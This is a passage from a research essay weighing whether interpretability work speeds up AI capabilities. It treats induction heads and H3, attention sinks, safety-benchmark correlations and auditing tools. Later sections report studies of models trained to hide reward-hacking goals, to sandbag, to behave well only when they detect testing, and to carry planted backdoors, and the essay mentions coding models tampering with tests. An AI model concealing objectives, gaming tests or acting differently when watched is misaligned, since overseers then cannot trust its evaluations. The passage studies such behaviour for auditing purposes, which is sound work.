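*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) lists the designs of eleven leading open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. Five use Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention in most of their layers, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion. Both of these models have three such layers for every attention layer. None of the eleven contains H3, Hyena or Mamba layers, and all keep some form of attention that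 can look up individual tokens.

The same survey covers a larger but hand-picked set of releases. None of the 6 models from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. These figures overstate the spread of state-space ideas, because Tan and colleagues also count as hybrids models that mix short-range with long-range attention and have no recurrent state. The leading American companies do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use state-space layers.

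In 2023, Chan responded to worries about H3 by saying that, as far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted with scaling. This is still true of the original H3 and Hyena, but it no longer holds up well as a general claim because relatives of H3 now perform much of the computation in models with trillions of parameters. Chan did not conclude from the record that researchers should publish everything.

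Researchers still use the ideas from 2022 to improve these models. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (November 2026) compares Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and two other designs with ordinary attention. It finds the four designs especially weak at prefix-matching retrieval, the behaviour Olsson and colleagues used to define induction heads. The models can learn substantial recall when trained on it directly, but ordinary training does not reliably teach it. The paper also reports changes to training that improve recall in Kimi Delta Attention.

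*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models, the linear layers determine what information to retrieve and the attention layers then retrieve it. Designers might use this finding to decide how many attention layers a model needs and where to put them.

### How much the designs owed to the finding

Counting citations can overstate or understate how much interpretability has contributed to capabilities. A citation shows that researchers knew of a work and chose to credit it, but they might have succeeded without it. Researchers sometimes settle on a design first and look for a motivation when they write the paper. They may also use an idea without citing it, and companies that keep their designs secret cite nothing.

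The H3 paper describes a design that drew substantially on interpretability research. Fu and colleagues used the tasks to diagnose a fault, then designed each part of the new layer to address one part of it. Their appendix also sketches how two layers of attention solve associative recall, following the account by Olsson and colleagues. The induction-head work gave them a reason to believe that results on a toy problem with 20 tokens were relevant to language.

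Yet Fu and colleagues could have reached the same diagnosis without interpretability research. They cite a 2016 paper for the associative recall task, which predates the work on induction heads by six years. Researchers can score the task from a model's answers alone, so they can learn that it recalls badly without looking inside the network. Many people already wanted a more efficient alternative to attention, and both linear attention and state-space models existed. Much of the speed came from FlashConv, an algorithm for running convolutions efficiently on graphics chips, which Fu and colleagues developed separately from the recall tests.

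The finding therefore probably sped up these designs rather than making them possible. In terms of the earlier calculation, *b* was above zero but limited by how soon others would have tried recall tests, and nobody has good evidence on whether that would have taken months or years. The tests have outlasted H3's particular solution, so the case is also relevant to the half of the norm that concerns developing metrics. A small test that takes little compute and measures something language models need is useful to anyone who designs them.

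### Early exit, attention sinks and registers

Other cases differ in how much the gain depended on looking inside the network, and in who did the looking.

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer by applying the final output step to intermediate layers. That answer often settles well before the last layer, and early-exit decoding saves computation by stopping once it does. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), Schuster and colleagues let a model stop at a different layer for each token once its confidence passed a threshold. They chose the threshold to keep the output within a set tolerance of the full model's, and reported speed-ups of up to three times. These gains probably did not depend on the logit lens, because in 2019 Elbayad and colleagues had already trained transformers to stop early.

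Attention sinks are a stronger case. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues noticed that many heads give much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to some tokens. This explained why models broke down on long conversations when engineers saved memory by discarding the oldest tokens. Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, and their models then stayed stable over 4 million tokens. This method generated text up to 22 times faster than recomputing the recent window at every step, though the models still could not use the text they had discarded. Without the finding, an engineer would have had little reason to keep four apparently useless tokens. In 2025, OpenAI built a learned version of the sink into its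 open-weight gpt-oss models.

Registers solved a similar problem in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Darcet and colleagues (2023) found that a few patches in plain parts of the image, such as sky, had activations about ten times larger than normal. The models seemed to be using these patches as scratch space and losing what they had recorded about the image there. Here too the remedy followed directly from the diagnosis, as Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, the registers, for the models to use instead. The large activations disappeared from the image patches, and the models improved at tasks that need detail at every point, such as outlining objects. Meta kept registers in DINOv3, a vision model with 7 billion parameters released in 2025.

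The work on attention sinks and registers is good evidence that studying a network's internals can improve its performance or efficiency. It is much weaker evidence about capability externalities, because the researchers were already trying to improve the models, and a norm among safety researchers would not have stopped them. Of the cases here, only the work on induction heads clearly began as safety research and was then used in another group's architecture.

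Scaling laws fall outside mechanistic interpretability, though including them would change this record more than any other case. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and companies have used these formulas to plan their largest training runs. People who count scaling laws as interpretability point out that they came from careful study of how networks learn, but researchers can fit one from the size, training data and final error of a set of models without examining any activations. Olsson and colleagues also treat the two fields as separate when they hope that their work on induction heads might form a bridge between interpretability and scaling laws. The large effect of scaling laws on capabilities is therefore not a reason to restrict mechanistic interpretability.

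### The same record as a reason for interpretability

Christopher Potts uses many of the same cases to defend the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he wrote in August 2025 for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He answers skeptics who had told him that interpretability does not lead to better models by pointing to registers, and to H3 and a later design called Based, both of which he traces to induction heads. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), the paper on Based, does cite Olsson and colleagues as well as H3 and Hyena.

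One early interpretability finding led unusually directly to a capability gain. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to visualize what the layers of an image classifier respond to. They saw that the first layers of the leading model were missing some kinds of detail, so they changed the size and spacing of its filters, which cut its error on ImageNet by 1.7 percentage points.

Potts also disputes the argument, often called the Bitter Lesson, that large-scale training always eventually beats designs based on human insight. His counterexample is position encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Researchers studied why early versions failed on long texts and replaced them with versions that scale better, and he thinks more computing power alone would not have been enough. If he is right, insights from interpretability can remain useful as models scale, which makes them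 more valuable to him but also gives supporters of the norm more reason to worry. Potts would like the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

Potts's statement that induction heads "led to better state space models" is stronger than the papers support. He has a reason to credit interpretability generously, and people who fear it also have a reason to overestimate its influence.

Potts is more critical of interpretability's contribution to safety. He thinks it may help in the long run but wrote that he still had no success story. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of the model's training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find the cause.

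A better example came with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations connected with the model's recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. This was evidence that ordinary testing had made the model look better than it was, and the researchers could hardly have got it from the model's answers alone. The benefit is hard to compare with H3's three points of perplexity, because no accepted scale measures how much a safety assessment has improved. For the same reason, capability gains are easier to document, so a count of published successes will tend to favour them.

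## Judging whether a project is likely to advance capabilities

We can see in hindsight from H3 and its successors that the work on induction heads helped capabilities, but a researcher choosing a project has much less evidence. A reasonable procedure is to ask who would use the result, measure how the project changes a model, and check whether the project's safety benchmark mostly tracks general capability. Before starting, the researcher lists the likely users, chooses the measurements and records the starting values. After getting results, the researcher measures again and reconsiders who the users might be, since the finding may differ a lot from the one expected.

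### Who would use the result, and for what

In Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire, researchers must answer a devil's-advocate question by naming a way their own work could hasten general capabilities. They must also say whether the work makes progress on tasks that capability researchers already pursue, and whether it improves safety only as a consequence of improving something else. No single answer determines whether a project is likely to advance capabilities. The devil's-advocate question suits interpretability especially well, because the field mostly produces knowledge, which other people can apply as they like.

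A useful answer to whether a project is likely to advance capabilities names who would use the result, what they would use it for, and what they would do without it. A colleague can dispute a specific answer such as "a company that serves a large model could switch off a third of its attention heads on short prompts, and probably wouldn't discover this on its own within a year". "Someone might build a better model with this" is too vague to help, because it is true of almost any finding.

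In the 2023 debate about H3, one commenter proposed judging a project's risk by whether it was exploratory or aimed at a question close to alignment. The commenter said that capability researchers had drawn on Anthropic's exploratory work on how transformers function. Targeted work by researchers who wanted to understand models' values had instead led to activation additions, a new alignment method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations while it runs. The commenter argued that capability improvements are easier to find than alignment improvements, so people who explore without a target will mostly find capability improvements. The commenter therefore advised studying models' values, or something else so close to alignment that any eventual use would be for alignment.

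A defender of exploratory work replied that its researchers want to understand models in general very well, rather than fix a particular problem in today's models. The defender said critics should therefore argue that such understanding is out of reach or would be useless, not complain that the work has produced few alignment methods. Another commenter added that targeted research helps with the problems it targets, whereas general understanding may help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

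This defends the benefits of exploratory work well, but the original commenter was mainly worried about the risks and expected large capability improvements to arrive before the alignment benefits. There was little evidence on either side, since the commenter was comparing only two research programmes.

A project with a safety-related target can still advance capabilities. Another participant worried that someone could use research on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) to build models with more of it. Engineers can also use activation additions to make a model more useful.

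In *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and McKernon consider it much safer to work out an AI system's values than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its plans to improve its planning. They also think that very narrow results, such as Nanda's analysis of modular addition, carry little risk. Finally, they distinguish between making models interpretable to humans and making them interpretable to AI. This distinction has become harder to apply because AI agents now write many of the descriptions of what a model's parts do, in ordinary language that both people and other AI systems can read.

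### Measuring a model before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise measuring both safety and general capabilities, which amounts to a before-and-after test. To measure capabilities, they suggest accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. For a language model, a team might use perplexity and some tests of reasoning and coding. It should also record the cost of training and running the model, since reducing that cost counts as a capability advance.

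Suppose a team changes how it trains a model so that auditors can find planted flaws more easily. It trains the model with and without the change, using the same data and computing power, and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of 100 | 40 | 62 |
| Accuracy on reasoning questions | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Cost of processing a million words | $1.00 | $0.85 |

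If accuracy varies by half a point between repeated training runs, the team can't conclude anything from the 0.3-point rise. The 15% saving is a capability advance, which a team measuring only accuracy would have missed.

This test works well for training methods and poorly for findings. Olsson and colleagues did not set out to improve any model when they described induction heads, so a before-and-after test would have shown no capability advance, but their finding was used in the design of H3. Most interpretability projects don't change the model they study, so they pass the test automatically and must be judged mainly by the question about users.

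A team could go further and give its finding to an AI research agent, with instructions to use it to make a small model cheaper or better. If the agent succeeds within a few days, other people's agents could too. But this trial is itself capability research, so the team would have to keep a successful result private. A failure on a small model would also be weak evidence about large ones.

### Checking what the benchmark tracks

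A project may aim to raise a benchmark score that would rise anyway as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to check for this. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They began by collecting the results of many language models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. In symbols, if *B* is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and *w* is the list of weights, then

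capability score of model *i* = (*Bw*)ᵢ.

A single score can summarise a model's results fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 71% of the variation in results. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. This measure uses only the order of the models. For *n* models without ties it is

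ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If their safety ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, only the last two differ, by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the safety ranks are instead 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14, and ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. With so few models, chance matters a great deal. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 41 give a correlation of 0.3 or more, but only 5 give 0.9 or more.

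Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% (0.4) as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
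| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives the conversational answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | resists automatically generated attacks on its restrictions | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
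| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. When a benchmark has a high positive correlation, ordinary progress will probably improve the score by itself. Some correlations were negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. The more capable chat models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to look for problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

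Their results also show that a benchmark's description is an unreliable guide to what it measures. Researchers give much the same reasons for studying every kind of robustness to adversaries, but ANLI, a set of language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while the three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions) had negative correlations. Ren and colleagues conclude that measurement should replace verbal argument. This is good advice for benchmarks, but researchers still need an argument about who is likely to use a finding, because no one can measure in advance what other people will do with it.

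The correlation tests a benchmark across many models and does not measure the effect of one project. For example, a project could improve a fixed model's TruthfulQA score by making the model more honest, without advancing capabilities. A project could also advance capabilities while improving a score on a benchmark with a low correlation, if its method makes training cheaper. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one.

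Two measures of calibration illustrate the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it combines calibration with how often the model is right. The root-mean-square calibration error measures only calibration, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%. A researcher can reasonably use the Brier score to compare two calibration techniques on the same model, but when different models are compared, the more accurate one will usually get the better score.

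Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency or hidden behaviours, because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Interpretability researchers therefore have to calculate the correlations for their own benchmarks.

### Finding hidden behaviours

Tests of whether a tool can find hidden behaviours are among the safer projects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic compared each neuron in fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose) with the same neuron in the originals. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors or other misbehaviour trained into them, and the comparison helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours.

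People who check models before release are the most likely users of such a test. Developers could also use the tools to find out why fine-tuning went wrong, which might save them some training runs, but they already have other ways to do this. A before-and-after test would compare how many hidden behaviours the auditor finds with and without the tool. The audited model, and therefore its capabilities, would stay the same.

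The auditor's capability can still affect the score. Shone and Dunlap sometimes had a Claude agent choose which neurons to examine, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of the same neurons. A team that switched to a stronger agent halfway through a project could therefore mistake the agent's effect on the score for an improvement in its tools. Teams should keep the auditor fixed when comparing tools, then repeat the comparison with auditors of different strengths to see how much of the score depends on the auditor.

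### The 2026 findings on single neurons

Research on the meaning of single neurons is harder to judge. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as those autoencoders do.

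In October 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. In Cammarata's view, neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things mostly because they have extended their original job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. The figures depend on how many weak activations one counts, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

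Reactions were divided. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) supported a narrower claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on unrelated texts, about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

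These findings could help auditors, who would no longer need to train a second network before examining the first, and people who want to run models more cheaply. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

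Skipping weak activations would avoid much less than nine-tenths of the work, because most of the work comes before anyone knows which activations are weak. Neurons of this type use two sets of weights to compute the activation and a third, of the same size, to pass on the result. Only the third can be skipped when the activation is weak, which reduces the arithmetic in those groups by at most 0.922 ÷ 3, or about 31%. The reduction in time would be smaller, because graphics chips are bad at skipping scattered numbers. An engineer could avoid more work by predicting the weak activations in advance. People had worked on that for years without Goodfire's findings, and Deja Vu, a 2023 system, already did it.

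inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found further limits. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a group of neurons that every token uses. Counting that group raises the share of neurons the model has to keep from about 8% to 18%. The study also compared models of different sizes, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

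If researchers use sparsity to measure interpretability, the same experiment could show a positive or a negative correlation with capability, depending on whether they measure the share or the number of neurons a model needs. Rewarding a small share would favour larger models, so scores would tend to rise with capability, while rewarding a small number would favour smaller models. The number is probably closer to what an auditor cares about, since an auditor has to read each neuron that matters.

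People outside safety teams also appear to be interested in this research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. OpenAI could want the work for safety, capabilities or both.

This research seems worth doing. It directly benefits auditors, and its most obvious capability use is modest and close to what others were already doing. But because it explores how networks function in general, its most important use may be one that nobody has identified yet. Researchers should reconsider each result as it arrives rather than treat the whole line of work as approved.

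### Trading performance for interpretability

Researchers can sometimes remove the performance loss that an interpretability method causes, so an initial loss doesn't guarantee that a project is safe. Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU), from 2022, changes the formula by which neurons turn their inputs into activations, to make each neuron easier to interpret. The first version made the model substantially worse at its tasks, but the researchers recovered the loss by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the activations. In the final version, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of neurons instead of 35%, and the model performed as well as an ordinary one.

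Both versions pass the before-and-after test, since neither made the model better than the ordinary one. The first would have done less for safety, because competing developers would have had little reason to use it without the firm regulation that Hendrycks and Mazeika think such methods need. The interpretability score also needs care, because SoLU may have made some features harder to find, and a count of readable neurons would not show this.

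Researchers should not rely on a trade-off between interpretability and capability to prevent capability advances. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image model, with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. If better learning and readable neurons often go together, a search for a more readable architecture may well produce a more capable one. A team working on such a method should measure capability throughout the project and decide beforehand what it will do if the new model is more capable than the old one.

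### Where the judgement fails

Some effects appear years after a project ends. Olsson and colleagues published their work on induction heads in 2022, and designs related to H3 reached models with trillions of parameters by 2026. No measurement in 2022 could have detected that. Researchers can at least keep their original forecasts and compare them with what happened. If many teams did this, the field would learn which kinds of results people tend to misjudge.

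People also choose labels to please an audience. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Readers tend to assume that anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases is safety research. Companies report scores that rise with capability because such scores make the companies look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers who need money describe capability work in terms that appeal to safety funders.

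Developers can report a score that correlates with capability as a measure of safety, even when the benchmark's creators say it is meant for something else. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes one set of questions that its creators intended only as a comparison. Scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported its results on the set as a measure of safety. A team filling in a questionnaire about its own project has a similar incentive to make the project look safe, so someone who gains nothing from the project should answer the devil's-advocate question.

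Projects are hardest to judge when their aim serves both safety and capabilities. One such aim is reducing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model that stops tampering with its tests is both safer and more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika list gaming faulty objectives as a hazard of advanced AI, but they also list helpfulness and following clear instructions as general capabilities.

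Different measures of capability can classify such a project differently. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70 of 100 coding tasks, but tampered with the tests on 20 of them, so it really solved only 50. After the project, it passes 62, having solved 60 and tampered on 2. Its score falls from 70 to 62 if the team counts passes, but rises from 50 to 60 if the team counts real solutions. Counting real solutions is better, and by that measure the project has advanced capabilities.

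The norm's strict wording rules out the team's project. That seems too harsh for a project that removed nine-tenths of the cheating, and the ratio that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would probably favour it. It is more useful to ask how much the team added to what developers would have done anyway. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix cheating that customers notice, so a safety researcher can contribute more by looking for kinds that customers miss.

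## Building tools for worst-case behaviour

Supporters of the norm have a good reason to favour tools that analyse AI systems' worst-case behaviour. Developers compete mainly on average performance, so a tool that exposes rare failures should be more useful for checking models than for making them more capable.

### Why averages hide rare failures

Average-case evaluation measures how a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case evaluation looks for the inputs on which it does worst. Best-case evaluation reports only the examples that went well. Interpretability researchers often evaluate their own tools this way, by presenting a circuit they could explain and leaving out the ones they could not. Räuker and colleagues warn that this practice makes people overrate a method and may draw the field towards methods that can explain only simple parts of a network.

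Suppose an assistant handles 96% of requests correctly, but deletes a customer's records on one request in a million. Fixing that fault would raise its average score by 0.0001 percentage points, which no developer would notice. A test of 10,000 requests would have about a 99% chance of missing the fault, and a test of a million would still have a 37% chance. The developer would need about 3 million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If customers send 100 million requests a day, the assistant will delete records about 100 times a day.

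The rate can also rise after release, because an attacker who learns which request causes the deletion can send it every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) adds the case of a model that looks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only when it finds them. The developer's tests might never contain the signs that trigger its bad behaviour.

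### Finding planted flaws in image models

A test set can reveal a failure only if it contains the feature that causes the failure. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore studied tools that generate images from scratch to reveal such features. They planted 12 trojans (backdoors) in an image classifier, so they knew what there was to find, and measured how well each tool helped people find them.

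They planted the trojans by training the classifier further on ImageNet with a few altered images or labels. Four of the trojans responded to a small patch such as a smiley face, four to a visual style such as wood grain, and four to an ordinary object. For example, a fork anywhere in a photograph could make the classifier label the photograph "cicada". Altering one image in 3,000 was enough to plant a patch or style trojan. The patch trojans worked more than 90% of the time, and the object trojans worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

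Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of them struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Feature synthesis doesn't need images that contain the trigger. In a typical version, a program pastes a random patch into pictures, measures how far the patch pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, and adjusts the patch to strengthen that effect. After many rounds, the patch should resemble the trigger.

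The researchers showed the output of nine synthesis methods to 100 people per method and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. None of the methods helped when the trigger was a style. Pictures of what individual inner neurons respond to were less useful than pictures built to maximise the wrong answer.

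A competition the next year invited people to beat the 49% and to find four further trojans that the organisers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team set a new record and that two entries found all four secret trojans, though trojans triggered by an image's style remained hard to identify. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes one of those two entries. The method turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how strongly a step in that direction would raise the score of a given answer. Its creator looked for concepts that affected the trojaned model but not an ordinary one. The other successful entry also compared the trojaned model with a clean one. Someone searching for a natural flaw usually has no clean copy, so these results probably overstate how well the methods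 would do in practice.

A tool of this kind can show that a failure exists and what triggers it, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, as the missed styles show. The methods work on classifiers of realistic size, and by 2026 much of the work on planted flaws had moved to language models.

### Auditing language models with hidden behaviours

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

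Blind exercises like this are fairly realistic, but they cannot show how often a tool succeeds. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked one team of auditors to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. The team could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a technique that works well in hindsight may not have helped a team working blind.

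Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other people normally. Another makes up citations about AI safety. The team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

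The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then named ten possible behaviours. It succeeded if one of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write as if it were the user | 53.2% |
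| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One reason is that a tool can distract the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

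Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where the agent had to discover that a model was hostile to AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without them and 8 of 16 with them. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with a helper model that wrote many prompts, so the autoencoders were not the best choice even here.

A good result on this benchmark means that an auditor with given tools and a given amount of time would often find behaviours like the planted ones. It doesn't show how badly a model could behave at worst. The approach does scale, since it already works with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the agent was small by the standards of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of tools that this one handled badly.

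### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Audits look for a behaviour nobody has named. Wu and Hilton study a narrower problem, in which someone can already specify the bad output and wants to know how likely it is. For a model *M*, inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D* and a bad output *t*, they want to estimate

*p* = Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*].

Random sampling is useless for estimating *p* when *p* is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples, because the count of failures is almost always zero. Importance sampling can solve this by making the rare event common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears, and only then, and the word appears in one prompt in a million. A researcher could sample prompts so that the word appears in one in ten, and give each prompt containing it a weight of 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵. A thousand prompts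 would then produce about 100 failures, giving an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

The method can count only the failures that the researcher finds. If the trigger is as hard to guess as a password, the estimate will be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from activations. Their main method of this kind runs the model on *n* ordinary inputs and splits each resulting activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make *n*² artificial activations (about 4.3 billion for 65,536 runs) and counts how many would produce the bad output. This method doesn't require an input that causes the failure, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

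They tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial kinds of text. The "bad" outputs were arbitrary single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers had measured with 4.3 billion samples. Importance sampling did best, and extrapolation still beat random sampling. To score an estimate *q* they used

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1,

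which is zero when *q* = *p* and punishes underestimates more. An estimate ten times too low costs about 6.7, and one ten times too high costs about 1.4. That suits a safety check, but the formula is undefined when the estimate is zero, which is a common way for importance sampling to fail.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fixed this with a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced an estimator that reaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the bad output, generates variations of them that still look typical, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates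 about equally, the new estimator was better on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

The Alignment Research Center has also worked on a more ambitious approach. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They describe the distribution of inputs by its cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and the variance, and work out how each layer changes them. For a network of width *n*, they proved that for a small enough error ε their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. In experiments with networks of width 256, it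 was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. When they estimated the probability of an event, its advantage grew as the event became rarer. However, these were simple, untrained networks with random weights.

An estimate of this kind gives a probability under a stated distribution of inputs, which a developer can multiply by the expected number of uses. It no longer applies if attackers choose the inputs. In 2026 the methods for language models still dealt with small transformers and single tokens, whereas the failures people fear involve long sequences of actions.

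### Proving bounds from an explanation

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used explanations of small networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. Each network's task was to output the largest number in a short list.

Suppose the list has four numbers between 1 and 100. There are 100 million such lists, and running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. Suppose a researcher has found that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies what it attends to. A program can compare how strongly the network attends to each number relative to each other number, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons, and then check that the network copies each number correctly. Combining these results gives a lower bound on accuracy with far less computation.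 The bound has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a weak bound.

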